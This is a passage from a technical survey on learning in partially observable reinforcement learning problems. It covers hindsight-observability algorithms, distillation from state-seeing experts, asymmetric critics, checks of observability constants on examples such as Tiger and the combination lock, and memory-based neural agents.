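A problem with four states, four observations and three actions has 51 free parameters. After a million steps, the square root in the bound is about 0.04 for a model that maximises the likelihood. The constant multiplying it is a polynomial in quantities such as $1/\alpha$ and the inverse of the rarest state's frequency, so the bound can be much larger. The theorem applies to any candidate with a small likelihood gap, but it gives no method for finding one, and the output of a local search such as Baum–Welch may have a large gap.

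When there are more states than observations, the agent must regularly play a sequence of actions that reveals the state over several steps, and no two states may have the same observation distribution. Even under these conditions, Zhang and colleagues construct problems in which recovering the parameters to an accuracy of order $1/S$ requires exponentially many observations in $S$. Future observations reveal the state well enough, but past observations rarely give the agent a belief that separates certain combinations of states. Without sufficiently different beliefs, the agent can't work out what each state does individually. An additional assumption about how strongly past observations affect the belief rules out these cases and makes the required number of observations polynomial again.

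The extra effort produces a model that works for new goals. Shaw and colleagues tested this in a simulated hallway where the agent had to reach a middle state with very noisy observations. A planner with rewards attached to observations could not distinguish being in the middle from being uncertain of its position, so it kept resetting unnecessarily. A planner with the reward attached to the recovered middle state behaved correctly once it had enough data. When the goal stayed the same as during learning, planners using the recovered model did about as well as those using a predictive state representation, which has no hidden states.

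With recovered parameters, an agent can also update its belief indefinitely from any starting point. Most existing methods for near-optimal control in a single long run rely on this, but Zhang and colleagues say it is an open question whether such control requires accurate parameters.

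## Extra information about the state during training

A learner can often use more information during training than the finished policy will have in use. For example, a simulator contains the exact position and speed of a robot that will later have only a camera. The policy must still choose its actions from observations alone, but the extra information helps the learner work out what those observations mean.

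### States shown after each episode

In *Learning in POMDPs is Sample-Efficient with Hindsight Observability*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) assume that the learner sees the hidden states of each episode after the episode ends. In one of their examples, a data centre's scheduler assigns jobs to servers without knowing how long each job will run, and learns the running times when the jobs finish.

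In the combination lock, the agent still acts on blank observations. But after a failure, it can tell from the list of states which action took it off the track. In the next episode, the agent repeats the earlier actions and tries a different one at that step. It fails at most $(A-1)(H-1)$ times, or 20 times in the lock with 21 steps and two actions, as if it saw the state while acting.

For POMDPs in general, Lee and colleagues give an algorithm called HOP-B (hindsight optimism with bonus). It repeats four steps:

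1. Estimate the transition and emission probabilities by counting, which is possible because the learner has seen the states.
2. Add bonuses to the reward for states and actions with little data. Up to logarithms, these are of order $\sqrt{H^3/n(s,a)}$ and $H\sqrt{O/n(s)}$, where $n$ counts past visits.
3. Use a POMDP planner to find the best policy for the estimated model with these bonuses.
4. Run the policy for one episode, then look at the states.

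The second bonus has no counterpart in fully observed problems. Even an agent that knew all the transition probabilities would have to visit a state to learn which observations it produces.

Up to logarithms and lower-order terms, HOP-B finds an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy after

$$\frac{SOH^5 + SAH^4}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes. This holds for every finite POMDP and contains neither $\alpha$ nor $\gamma$, because the learner never has to infer the states from the observations. For the 21-step lock and $\varepsilon = 1/2$, the expression is about 100 million, which is more than the number of action sequences. With 41 steps it is about 2.8 billion, while the number of sequences has grown to 1.1 trillion.

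Lee and colleagues also prove that learning requires at least on the order of $SO/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. In their hard problem, the agent lands in one of two states at random and has to choose the action that suits it. Each observation is only slightly more likely in one state than in the other, so the learner has to find out which state makes each of the $O$ observations more likely. Seeing the states immediately instead of afterwards wouldn't reduce the number of episodes needed, because the final policy has to rely on the observations anyway.

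HOP-B needs a planning oracle in step 3. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* that this can be a problem even when the true model is $\gamma$-observable, because the model estimated from little data may not be. The quasipolynomial planner for observable problems then has no guarantee.

### Several observations of each state

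Guo, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Learning of POMDPs with Multiple Observations In Hindsight*, study a learner that never sees the states. After each episode, it receives $k-1$ more independent observations from every state it visited, much as a player can reload saved positions in a game. This doesn't help in the lock, because the extra observations before the last step are as uninformative as the original ones. The learner still needs on the order of $A^{H-1}$ episodes.

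The extra observations do help in Tiger. Merging the two coin-flip states into one, as in the discussion of predictive state representations, leaves three states, in which the probability of hearing left is 0.85, 0.15 and 0.5. The coin-flip state's distribution is the average of the other two, so the learner can't distinguish it from an even mixture of the two real-growl states using one signal. With two signals from the same state it can, because the coin-flip state gives "left" twice with probability 0.25 and the mixture does so with probability 0.3725.

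The general condition uses a larger emission matrix with one row for each series of $k$ observations:

$$\mathbb{O}_h^{\otimes k}(o_1, \dots, o_k \mid s) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \mathbb{O}_h(o_i \mid s).$$

A POMDP is $(\alpha, k)$-multi-observation revealing if, at every step, this matrix has a left inverse that increases the $\ell_1$ length of a vector by a factor of at most $1/\alpha$. For $k = 1$, this is the revealing condition with $\ell_1$ length instead of Euclidean length. Guo and colleagues prove that any problem that meets the condition for one value of $k$ also meets it for every larger value, and that some problems meet it only for larger values.

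A simpler condition compares the states in pairs. A POMDP is $\alpha$-distinguishable if

$$\|\mathbb{O}_h(\cdot \mid s) - \mathbb{O}_h(\cdot \mid s')\|_1 \ge \alpha \quad \text{for all } s \ne s'$$

at every step. The three-state Tiger has $\alpha = 0.7$. The four-state version isn't distinguishable at all, because its two coin-flip states have identical columns, so the condition depends on how the modeller defines the hidden states.

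Every multi-observation revealing problem is distinguishable. Conversely, every $\alpha$-distinguishable problem is $(1/2, k)$-multi-observation revealing once $k$ is of order $\sqrt{O}\log(SO)/\alpha^2$. Guo and colleagues prove the converse with statistical tests of whether $k$ observations came from a given state. With enough observations the tests are rarely wrong, and the table of their results is then almost a left inverse of the large matrix.

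Their first algorithm applies optimistic maximum likelihood to the batches of $k$ observations, while its policies use only the first observation in each batch. It inherits the intractable search over models. The second, OST (optimism with state testing), avoids that search. It tests whether two batches came from the same state, gives matching batches the same arbitrary label, and then proceeds much like HOP-B. If every extra observation counts as a sample, OST needs on the order of

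$$\frac{\mathrm{poly}(H)}{\varepsilon^2}\left(SO + \frac{SA\sqrt{O}}{\alpha^2} + \frac{SA\,O^{2/3}}{\alpha^{4/3}}\right)$$

samples, up to logarithms. It still needs a planning oracle.

### Part of the state during the episode

The 2024 conference version of Guo and colleagues' paper describes a model, introduced by Shi and colleagues in 2023, in which the agent immediately sees part of the hidden state. The agent can use this information to choose its actions, but a policy that relies on it also needs it at deployment.

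Learning can still be hard when part of the state stays hidden. In a latent MDP, for example, the agent sees everything except the context, but the number of episodes needed to learn can grow exponentially with the number of contexts.

Choosing which part of the state to see may not help either. Suppose the hidden state of a lock is two bits, which the environment redraws at random at every step, keeping them equal while the agent is on track and different after a failure. Either bit alone is a fair coin flip, so an agent that sees one bit per step learns nothing about its progress before the end. It needs on the order of $A^{H-1}$ episodes, whereas an agent that sees both bits faces an ordinary MDP.

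### Copying an expert that sees the state

Robotics researchers often use a simulator's states for expert distillation. They first train an expert that sees the state, so its training is an ordinary MDP problem. They then train a student to predict the expert's actions from observations alone, so the student never has to explore a partially observed problem by itself.

Distillation fails in Tiger because the expert knows where the tiger is. The expert opens the prize door immediately and never listens, so even with more demonstrations the student would have no example of listening to copy. At the start of an episode, the expert opens each door half the time, so a student that reproduces these frequencies opens a random door and earns −45 on average. If the episode ends when a door opens, an agent that listens until one side leads by two growls earns about 4 on average, after subtracting the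 penalties for listening.

Distillation can also fail when there is no information to gather. Suppose two equally likely states look the same to the student. The first action is worth 1 in the first state, the second action is worth 0.1 in the second state, and each is worth nothing in the other state. The expert, which sees the state, takes each action half the time. A student that copies these frequencies earns 0.275 on average, but always taking the first action would earn 0.5. The student does worse because the expert's action frequencies don't reflect how much each action is worth. Cai and colleagues prove that for every $\gamma$ below 1, there are one-step $\gamma$-observable problems in which distillation loses almost $(1-\gamma)/4$, even with unlimited data.

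They also give a condition under which distillation works. A POMDP satisfies the deterministic filter condition if there are unknown functions $\psi_h$ such that

$$s_1 = \psi_1(o_1), \qquad s_h = \psi_h(s_{h-1}, a_{h-1}, o_h) \quad \text{for } h \ge 2.$$

This condition is equivalent to requiring that the full history always determines the current state. It is slightly stronger than posterior determinism, which doesn't require the first observation to identify the first state. The Tiger problem fails the condition because no finite number of growls makes the agent certain of the state.

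The condition covers Block MDPs, $m$-step decodable problems for any $m$, and deterministic problems with a fixed first state, such as the combination lock. Cai and colleagues' method trains an expert on the underlying MDP, then runs it and records which state follows each combination of previous state, action and observation. The student uses this record as a decoder, with its own last guess as the previous state at every step. If the decoder makes a mistake in at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of episodes, the student's expected total reward is at most $H\varepsilon$ below the expert's.

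Both the number of episodes and the computing time are polynomial in $S$, $A$, $O$, $H$ and $1/\varepsilon$. In the T-maze with a corridor of twenty cells, this avoids the factor $A^m$ of about 31 billion, because during training the learner sees which way the sign pointed. The student keeps that direction in its decoded state, so the method also works if the agent can stand still in the corridor.

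Cai and colleagues tested the method on small random problems with two or three states and up to ten steps. Distillation had the highest average reward in all eight comparisons, though its lead was often smaller than the spread of the results. In one ten-step deterministic problem it earned 7.26, compared with 6.41 for a standard asymmetric actor-critic method.

### A critic that sees the state

Actor-critic methods train an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates their values to guide the actor's updates. In an asymmetric version, the critic receives the hidden state, while the actor receives only the history. Only the actor is needed at deployment. Unlike an expert, the critic evaluates the actor's own behaviour, so its estimates can reflect the benefit of listening in Tiger.

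A critic that sees only the state gives biased estimates, so it needs the history as well. In Tiger, the value of "tiger on the left" depends on the growls so far, because they influence which door the actor will open.

The standard method also wastes data in $\gamma$-observable problems. It does little computation per episode, so if finding a good policy takes more than polynomial time, the method also needs more than polynomially many episodes. Cai and colleagues prove this using the lower bound for planning time, so their proof needs a hardness assumption that supports that bound, such as that 3-SAT can't be solved in time $2^{O(\sqrt{n})}$.

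Their own version does more computing per episode. It first explores with policies that see the state and estimates a model. States that are almost impossible to reach would spoil the estimate, so the method redirects the probability of reaching them to other states, which keeps the model observable. From this model it computes an approximate belief $\hat b(s \mid z)$ for every window $z$ of recent observations and actions. It then updates the actor for all windows at once:

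$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid z) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid z)\, \exp\Bigl(\eta \sum_s \hat b(s \mid z)\, Q(z, s, a)\Bigr).$$

Here $Q(z, s, a)$ is the critic's estimate and $\eta$ is the step size. The sum averages the critic's values over the states that the actor can't tell apart, so the actor can improve its response to a window it has never encountered.

This method needs only polynomially many episodes, whereas BaSeCAMP, which does not observe the states, needs quasipolynomially many. The computing time is still quasipolynomial, because the number of windows is of order $(OA)^L$, where the window length $L$ is proportional to $\log(SH/\varepsilon)/\gamma^4$. If the accuracy of listening falls from 85% to 65%, the bound on the number of episodes needed to learn the beliefs grows by a factor of at most about 5.4, while $L$, which is in the exponent of the computing time, grows by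 a factor of about 30.

### Distillation against direct reinforcement learning

Many robots fall between the cases in which distillation provably works and those in which it fails like Tiger. Their cameras show nearly everything, but sometimes something blocks the view. *To Distill or Decide?* models this with the $\delta$-perturbed Block MDP, in which

$$\mathbb{O}_h(o \mid s) = (1-\delta)\,\widetilde{\mathbb{O}}_h(o \mid s) + \delta\, E_h(o \mid s).$$

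Under $\widetilde{\mathbb{O}}_h$, no two states can produce the same observation, as in an exact Block MDP. With probability $\delta$, the observation instead comes from an arbitrary distribution $E_h$, which may produce observations that normally come from another state.

A belief computed from the last $L$ steps, starting from a uniform guess, then differs from the exact belief by at most

$$2\sqrt{S}\,(8\delta)^{L/2}$$

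on average, in $\ell_1$ distance. With a million states and one corrupted image in 1,000, five steps are enough to bring this below 0.012. The earlier result for $\gamma$-observable problems requires a window of at least order $\log S$, however small $\delta$ is. The new bound says nothing for $\delta \ge 1/8$, which includes listening in Tiger at 85% accuracy.

The proof multiplies the total variation distance between the two beliefs by the largest ratio between their probabilities, then tracks the square root of this product. On average, each observation multiplies that square root by at most $\sqrt{8\delta}$. Tracking the distance alone wouldn't be enough, because an observation doesn't always shrink it by a factor that depends only on $\delta$, even on average.

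For direct reinforcement learning, which ignores the simulator's states, the paper adapts BaSeCAMP and bounds its loss by

$$(8\delta)^{L/3}\, \mathrm{poly}(S, O, H)$$

when total rewards are at most 1. The time and data are of order $(OA/\delta)^{O(L)}$, times a polynomial in $S$ and $H$. For $\delta$ below 1/8, a designer can therefore make the loss as small as desired with a longer window, at a rapidly growing cost.

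The result for distillation depends on how the state moves. If transitions are deterministic, each observation adds evidence about a state that random movement never blurs, so the student is seriously uncertain only in the first few steps. Its loss relative to the expert is at most

$$O(\delta) + 2H\sqrt{S}\,(8\delta)^{L/2}.$$

A longer window reduces the second term but not the first.

Random transitions can keep the student uncertain throughout the episode. Suppose the environment draws a new state at every step, the expert names that state, and 1% of observations show the wrong one. Earlier observations don't help, so the student misnames the state 1% of the time, whatever the length of its window. Over 100 steps, it deviates from the expert at least once in 63% of episodes. In general, the total variation distance between the student's and the expert's trajectories can be of order $\min(1,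 \delta H)$.

This lower bound concerns imitation, not reward. Direct reinforcement learning has no advantage in the example, because no policy without access to the state can do better than the student. It has an advantage when uncertainty changes the best action, because the expert the student imitates never has to allow for uncertainty.

The experiments used three simulated walking tasks from DeepMind's control suite: a two-legged walker that runs, a dog that walks and a humanoid that walks. The students saw camera images, normally the last three frames. The comparison covered three methods:

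- behaviour cloning, in which the student copies 2,000 recorded episodes of the expert;
- DAgger, in which the student acts and the expert labels the situations the student gets into;
- direct reinforcement learning from images, for 50,000 episodes.

Without added noise, DAgger performed best on all three tasks and took less time than reinforcement learning. Behaviour cloning was competitive on the walker but fell behind on the other two. In a test with episodes of 50 to 450 steps, behaviour cloning's errors grew faster with episode length than DAgger's.

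The researchers then made the transitions random by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 to the humanoid's and the dog's motor commands. The advantage of reinforcement learning over DAgger generally grew with the noise. Longer windows of up to four frames sometimes helped reinforcement learning but did not help DAgger.

This pattern fits the theory, but other measurements support it less clearly. Networks trained to predict the state from up to five frames made persistent errors. On a scale where always guessing the average gives an error of 1, the error was 0.82 for the angular velocity of the left ankle and 0.006 for the angle of the left elbow. The images may not determine the state exactly, or the networks may have been too limited. A rough measure of how quickly old history becomes irrelevant also didn't predict which tasks suited reinforcement learning.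 The measure was worst for the dog, where reinforcement learning came closest to the best performance.

Changing the expert can improve distillation. When the motor noise was 0.2, students learned more from some experts trained with stronger noise than from the expert trained at 0.2. The improvement was large for the humanoid and modest for the dog, and it disappeared without motor noise. An expert trained with stronger noise may act more similarly in similar states, so a student's mistakes are less serious when it confuses those states. The better students did tend to have experts whose actions were easier to predict from images.

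None of the three tasks required the agent to gather information deliberately, so the results don't show that distillation would work in problems like Tiger.

### What each method costs and needs at deployment

The gap between data and computing requirements is clearest under hindsight observability. Polynomially many episodes are enough for every finite POMDP, but learning is still at least as hard computationally as approximate planning, because anyone who knows the model can simulate the states that the learner would see. The belief-weighted actor-critic method needs polynomial data but quasipolynomial time. OST, like HOP-B, leaves the planning to an oracle. The guarantees for distillation and direct reinforcement learning bound both data and computing time.

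| Method and assumption | Episodes | Computing time | Needed at deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOP-B, any finite POMDP | Polynomial | Depends on a planning oracle | A policy that may use the whole history |
| OST, distinguishable states | Polynomial, with extra observations | Depends on a planning oracle | The same, with one observation per step |
| Distillation, deterministic filter | Polynomial | Polynomial | The decoder and its last guess |
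| Belief-weighted actor-critic, $\gamma$-observable | Polynomial | Quasipolynomial | A window of order $\log(SH/\varepsilon)/\gamma^4$ |
| Direct reinforcement learning, $\delta$-perturbed Block MDP | Exponential in $L$ | Exponential in $L$ | A window of $L$ steps |

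## How far the assumptions hold in practice

The constants $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and $\rho$ describe how much the observations reveal about the hidden state. Computing them requires the emission matrix, which the learner doesn't know, but the optimistic maximum likelihood algorithm of Liu and colleagues needs $\alpha$ as an input.

### What data can show about the constants

Fitting a model and then computing $\alpha$ from it is circular, because the parameter-recovery theorem of Zhang and colleagues already assumes a positive lower bound on $\alpha$.

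Raw counts sometimes give a lower bound on $\alpha$ without any fitted model. Let $P$ be the table of probabilities of two successive observations, with a row for each value of the later one. It factors as $P = \mathbb{O}B$, where $B$ holds the joint probabilities of the later hidden state and the earlier observation. The entries of $B$ are nonnegative and add up to 1, so $B$ can't lengthen any vector, and therefore

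$$\sigma_S(\mathbb{O}) \ge \sigma_S(P).$$

For the listening action in Tiger, the singular values of $P$ are 0.5 and 0.245, so the counts show that $\alpha$ is at least 0.245. Its true value is 0.7. With 10,000 episodes, the sampling error in $P$ is below 0.04 with probability 99.9%, so $\alpha$ is still guaranteed to be at least about 0.2.

This check works in only one direction, because a small second singular value of $P$ doesn't imply a small $\alpha$. In the earlier example where the tiger picks a door at random with probability 0.98 after every step, the singular value is only 0.005, although $\alpha$ is still 0.7. The check also requires knowing $S$, and it covers only states that the data reach. In the combination lock, all counts before the last step look the same as in a problem with a single state, so an agent that hasn't yet entered the secret sequence has no evidence of a second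 state.

Labelled data help more, because a classifier that guesses the state from one observation is a decoder, and its success rate in its worst state is a lower bound on $\rho$. Suppose a company has 1,000 labelled customer messages for each of 50 possible requests, and a classifier trained on other data correctly identifies at least 80% of the messages for each request. After allowing for sampling error in all 50 rates at once, we can be 95% confident that $\rho$ is at least 0.74. Because this bound is above 1/2, it also implies that $\gamma \ge 2\rho - 1 \ge 0.48$. However, someone has to label the messages, and messages at every step of a conversation have to be as informative as the labelled ones.

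A user can always measure how good the learned policy is by running it. If the total reward lies between 0 and 1, about 18,400 episodes are enough to estimate its average to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, whatever the structure of the problem. But these runs don't show how far that average is from $V^\star$, and a PAC guarantee needs the structural assumption only for this comparison with the best policy. In the lock, for example, nearly every policy earns 0, and a user could run a poor policy any number of times without learning that another policy earns 1.

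Steier advises practitioners to check the assumptions before relying on any such guarantee, but admits that some can rarely be checked. Steier's example is a technical condition on value functions in fully observed problems, so the difficulty exists even without partial observability, which adds to it.

### Securing a condition with a sensor

A designer who can't measure a constant can sometimes find a lower bound for it. Adding a sensor never lowers $\gamma$, because ignoring part of an observation can't increase the $\ell_1$ distance between two observation distributions. If the new sensor alone guarantees $\gamma = 0.5$, the combined sensors guarantee at least that. The designer needs to know only the new sensor's error rates, which a bench test can measure.

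An operator can put a different marker in each of several corridors that look identical. If the robot's camera reads the marker with probability $\lambda$ at every step and otherwise misses it, $\gamma$ for telling the corridors apart is at least $\lambda$. For a diagnostic test of a single illness, $\gamma$ equals the sensitivity plus the specificity minus 1. A test that detects 90% of cases and clears 80% of healthy patients has $\gamma = 0.7$, the same value as for a growl in Tiger.

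The floor on $\gamma$ holds only if the sensor works at every step and separates all the hidden states, including those the designer forgot to list. It doesn't apply to $\alpha$. Pairing a growl with an unrelated picture drawn from 10,000 possibilities leaves $\gamma$ at 0.7 but lowers $\alpha$ to 0.007. Someone who adds a camera should therefore use a guarantee based on $\gamma$ or one designed for large observation spaces.

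A sensor available only in training can also help. For example, a motion-capture system in the laboratory can record the states of each episode. This provides hindsight observability, under which any finite POMDP can be learned in polynomially many episodes.

### Five kinds of problem

Liu and colleagues list robotics, games and medical diagnosis among the applications of partially observable learning, but give no constants for them. The verdicts in this table are judgements about typical versions of each problem.

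| Problem | Does one observation separate the states? | Do several future observations? | Does a short window determine the state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot among look-alike corridors | No | Yes, if some walk tells all the places apart | Only if the robot can't linger |
| Video game with stacked frames | No, a frame lacks speeds | Usually | Yes, while everything relevant stays on screen |
| Medical treatment | Only with an informative test at every step | Yes, if some series of tests separates the illnesses | No, if the tests are noisy |
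| Card game with cards never shown | No | Often not | No |
| Dialogue with a hidden intent | Only if every message reflects the intent | Yes, if a clarifying question does | Rarely |

**Look-alike corridors.** *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents POBAX, a benchmark for testing learned memory that includes grid mazes of this kind. The agent starts at a random place and sees only the 3-by-2 patch of cells in front of it. Two places with the same view have identical columns in the emission matrix, so $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are 0. If at most five places share a view, guessing among them gives $\rho \ge 1/5$. This bound helps a planner that has a map, but it doesn't help a learner.

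The multi-step condition is more promising. If one fixed walk of $m-1$ steps produces a different series of views from every starting place, the $m$-step constant is at least 1. But the bound on the number of episodes still contains $A^m$, which is 177,147 for three actions and a walk of ten steps ($m = 11$). A map of the corridors would remove the need to learn the transitions, and is usually the easier solution in a building.

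Game-playing agents commonly receive the last four frames stacked as a single input. Efroni and colleagues introduced $m$-step decodability partly to explain this practice. With four frames and 18 joystick actions, $A^m$ is $18^4 = 104{,}976$, which is large but doesn't grow with the length of the game.

The condition fails when something relevant leaves the screen. In Crafter, a survival game in POBAX, enemies and objects continue to exist after they disappear from view. POBAX also crops out the inventory display, so the agent has to remember items it may have collected hundreds of steps earlier.

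**Medical treatment.** If a patient's undiagnosed illness doesn't change during treatment, the problem is a latent MDP, usually without strong separation. The multi-step condition requires only that some series of tests be informative, and medicine has many informative tests. If the illness progresses, the latent MDP no longer fits, but the multi-step condition can still hold.

The number of episodes is a more serious obstacle than the choice of condition, because each episode is one patient and even the rate for fully observed problems came to 96,000 episodes with four states. A guarantee that relies on free exploration is therefore of little use here without a simulator or existing records. Trying random treatments on patients also raises ethical concerns.

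In a card game, two deals that differ only in cards nobody ever sees or acts on produce the same observations forever, so the multi-step condition fails for every $m$. This failure is harmless because the model can merge the two deals into one state. Hidden cards that influence an opponent's betting are a real difficulty. In two-player Texas hold'em, the opponent's two cards can be any of 1,225 combinations, and the condition requires that no two different mixtures of these hands lead to the same betting. A good opponent deliberately plays some strong and weak hands alike, so the condition's constant is likely to be tiny or zero.

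Learning theory may be the wrong framework for card games. The rules specify how the cards are dealt and who sees them, so only the opponent's strategy is unknown. Strong poker programs compute their play from these rules, which makes the task closer to planning than to learning.

A caller's intent is hidden but usually stays fixed during a conversation, and asking a clarifying question works like listening in the Tiger problem. If one question separates the possible requests, the multi-step condition holds with $m = 2$. The one-step condition is harder to satisfy because replies such as "yes" or "thank you" fit almost any request. A window of recent messages isn't enough either if the caller explained the problem at the start. To retain that earlier information, a designer could include the system's current estimate of the request in every observation, but the estimate would be only as accurate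 as the classifier that produced it.

### A published bound applied to Tiger

The best bound above for multi-step revealing problems is the one that Chen and colleagues derived from B-stability. For the four-state Tiger with $m = 2$, $H = 20$, $\alpha \approx 0.24$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and without constants and logarithms, it comes to

$$\frac{S^2 A^m H^3 (S^2A + SO)}{\alpha^2 \varepsilon^2} = \frac{16 \times 9 \times 8{,}000 \times 56}{0.0576 \times 0.01} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{11}.$$

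That is 110 billion episodes. If the states and observations include the last payoff, as a learner would need, it is about 150 billion.

The guarantee would also be almost worthless at this accuracy, because an agent could meet it without any data. The theorem scales the total reward to lie between 0 and 1. In Tiger, the total reward for twenty actions ranges from −2,000 to 200, so $\varepsilon = 0.1$ corresponds to 220 points. An agent that always listens earns −20, which is at most 220 points less than any other agent can earn, so always listening is 0.1-optimal.

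A useful guarantee would have to be much tighter. Listening until one side leads by two growls earns about 19 points per episode, and waiting for a lead of three earns about 16. The same formula gives about $6 \times 10^{14}$ episodes for a guaranteed loss of at most 3 points, roughly the difference between these two rules.

A learner that knows the optimal policy has this form, but not which lead to wait for, could try leads of one to five growls for 2,000 episodes each. The average reward for a lead of two would have a standard error of about 1 point, small enough to identify the best rule in nearly every run. The bound is 60 billion times larger than the 10,000 episodes this takes.

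That learner has a large advantage, since someone told it what a good policy looks like. A neural network isn't told this, so its training budget gives a fairer idea of the scale. Tao and colleagues train their agents on a small memory task for a million steps, which would be 50,000 episodes of Tiger, and remark that modern networks easily handle most of the small classic problems.

Part of the gap arises because the bound covers every problem with the same sizes and the same $\alpha$, including ones built to be difficult. Another part comes from the proof, which adds up worst cases that may never occur together. The matching lower bounds don't establish how much of the gap comes from each. In the one-step case, Chen and colleagues prove their lower bound for a family of problems with a revealing constant of at most $1/(5H)$, or 0.01 for twenty steps. For every algorithm, some problem in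 that family requires many episodes, but this doesn't establish how many Tiger requires.

The formula can still help practitioners compare the effects of episode length and listening accuracy. Doubling the episode length multiplies the bound by 8, while lowering the accuracy of listening from 85% to 65% multiplies it by almost 30. This suggests that a better microphone may help more than a faster simulator. But these are ratios between upper bounds, and the actual number of episodes needed may change less, so the formula is not a sound basis for setting a training budget.

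### Natural or restrictive?

Researchers disagree about how much the conditions exclude. Liu and colleagues describe the problems outside the weakly revealing class as pathological, because their observations don't distinguish certain hidden states. Chen and colleagues call the weakly revealing condition natural in their paper on lower bounds.

A mathematical argument supports this view. If a problem has at least as many observations as states and its emission probabilities are chosen at random, $\alpha$ is positive with probability 1. But a positive $\alpha$ can still be too small for a useful guarantee. With two states and two observations, if the probability of the first observation in each state is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, $\gamma$ is below 0.1 in 19% of cases and below 0.02 in 4%.

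The excluded problems can be common in practice, even if they are mathematically exceptional, because real problems aren't drawn at random. Builders make corridors identical on purpose, and engineers commonly design screens that show nothing between two events. Such designs produce exact zeros.

The field's history also suggests that researchers find their own conditions too narrow. Liu and colleagues dropped earlier requirements on the transitions and added the multi-step condition. Efroni and colleagues note that their image-based problems needn't satisfy the rank condition. In the work on B-stability, Chen and colleagues call the regularity condition for predictive state representations unnatural in many known examples and replace it. Allen, Kirtland and colleagues say in *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (2024) that problems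 in which each observation identifies the state are rare.

Both sides can be right, because they mean different things by the condition. Requiring the observations to provide some information about every relevant hidden fact is a mild condition if they can do so over several steps, but a strong one if they must do so at every step, with a constant large enough for a practical bound. Most of the five problems above meet only the weaker requirement.

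### Agents that learn what to remember

Practitioners usually don't check any of these conditions. They give the agent a neural network with a memory and train it to earn reward. A recurrent network keeps a list of numbers that it updates at every step. A transformer instead stores a window of past inputs and learns which of them to use. Both are commonly trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which improves the policy through small updates.

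*Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs* (Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov, 2022) added support for this approach. Later studies by Allen and colleagues and by Tao and colleagues both cite its results as a reason for using recurrent PPO. Tao and colleagues also cite it for the warning that scores on these tasks can depend more on implementation details than on how well an algorithm copes with missing information.

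Some simulated walking tasks hide either the positions or the speeds of the joints. On two of these tasks, a four-legged "ant" and a two-legged walker, recurrent networks that saw only the positions beat memoryless networks that saw the full state, over 30 runs per agent. The hidden speeds therefore can't have been the main obstacle on those two tasks. In a grid maze, running 256 copies of the environment in parallel instead of 64 improved learning with the same total number of steps. Wider networks also helped.

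For POBAX, Tao and colleagues therefore chose only tasks that are "memory improvable". This means that an agent with more information about the state clearly outperforms one with less, with the other settings roughly equal. The tasks include:

- a T-maze with a corridor of ten cells;
- RockSample, in which a rover tests rocks with a noisy sensor and collects the good ones;
- a one-player version of Battleship on a 10-by-10 grid, where the agent learns only whether its last shot was a hit;
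- walking tasks from images or speeds alone, two grid mazes and the modified Crafter.

The experiments compared a recurrent network, the same network with an extra training signal from Allen and colleagues, and Transformer-XL, a transformer with an extended memory. Each method ran 30 times with the best learning rate and similar settings from an earlier search, which mostly used five runs per setting. Training lasted 1 million steps on T-maze, 5 million on RockSample and 10 million on Battleship. All three methods did better than the agents without memory but worse than the agents with more information.

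In the older POPGym benchmark (Morad and colleagues, 2023), memory didn't seem to help in games such as Battleship. Tao and colleagues attribute the disagreement to settings that earlier studies hadn't tuned. If they are right, a negative result for a memory method is weak evidence against the method unless it was tuned for the task.

A more recent experiment separates the capacity to remember from the ability to learn. Nasir, James and colleagues (2026), in *State Trace Rationale as Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning*, trained Transformer-XL agents on 60 tasks in a 9-by-9 grid world. The agent sees a 5-by-5 area and isn't told the goal or the rules for turning one object into another. It gets a single reward at the end of an episode of up to 243 steps, and its memory covers the entire episode.

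Half of the agents had an additional task in training. At every step they predicted a short description of the situation, including their position, the goal, the next subgoal and what they were carrying. The simulator generated the correct descriptions, and the policy never received them as input. With ten runs for each configuration, the results depended strongly on the type of task:

| Type of task (15 of each) | Ordinary agent | Agent that also predicts descriptions |
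|---|---|---|
| The goal object is already there | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| The agent must make the object, then reach or hold it | Fails outright on some | Better on all 15 |
| The agent must make the object, then place it beside another | Poor | Poor, but considerably better on almost half |
| An earlier step requires lining up two objects | Fails | Fails |

Both agents could look back over the whole episode, so limited memory can't explain the difference. Predicting the descriptions trained the network to keep track of information whose usefulness it couldn't yet learn from the rare rewards. On two of the harder tasks, Nasir and colleagues tested which parts of the description mattered. Predicting only the position and the effect of the last action worked well, but predicting only the goal and subgoal left the average return at around 0.1.

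The last type of task resembles the combination lock. The agent receives no reward until it completes a chain of steps, and it isn't rewarded for lining up the objects. On these tasks, even extra information about the hidden state during training wasn't enough.

Some methods with proofs have also been tested on benchmarks. *Provable Representation with Efficient Planning for Partial Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2023) combines a statistical analysis with tests on standard control tasks, where its algorithm performed well against leading methods. The distillation experiments described earlier also tested a theory's predictions on simulated walkers. These results show that an idea from a proof can still work with neural networks. They don't test the theorem itself, because the proof assumes exact optimisation and the experiments use a trained network instead.

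### A test for missing memory

Allen and colleagues developed the $\lambda$-discrepancy to measure whether an agent needs more memory. Using it doesn't require knowing the hidden states. It compares two ways of estimating the value of an observation. Monte Carlo estimation averages the total rewards that followed the observation. One-step temporal-difference learning relies on the current estimate for the next observation, so it ignores any earlier history that still matters. A parameter $\lambda$ moves smoothly from the second method ($\lambda = 0$) to the first ($\lambda = 1$). The $\lambda$-discrepancy is the size of the difference between the estimates for two values of $\lambda$.

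For example, in the T-maze, a blue sign at the start means that the reward of 1 is up at the junction, and a red sign means that it is down. An agent without memory always goes up. Monte Carlo estimation gives the blue sign a value of 1 and the red sign a value of 0. One-step learning gives both signs a value of 0.5, because both lead to the same blank corridor, which has a value of 0.5. The difference between the two sets of estimates shows that the agent's observation in the corridor leaves out information relevant to the reward.

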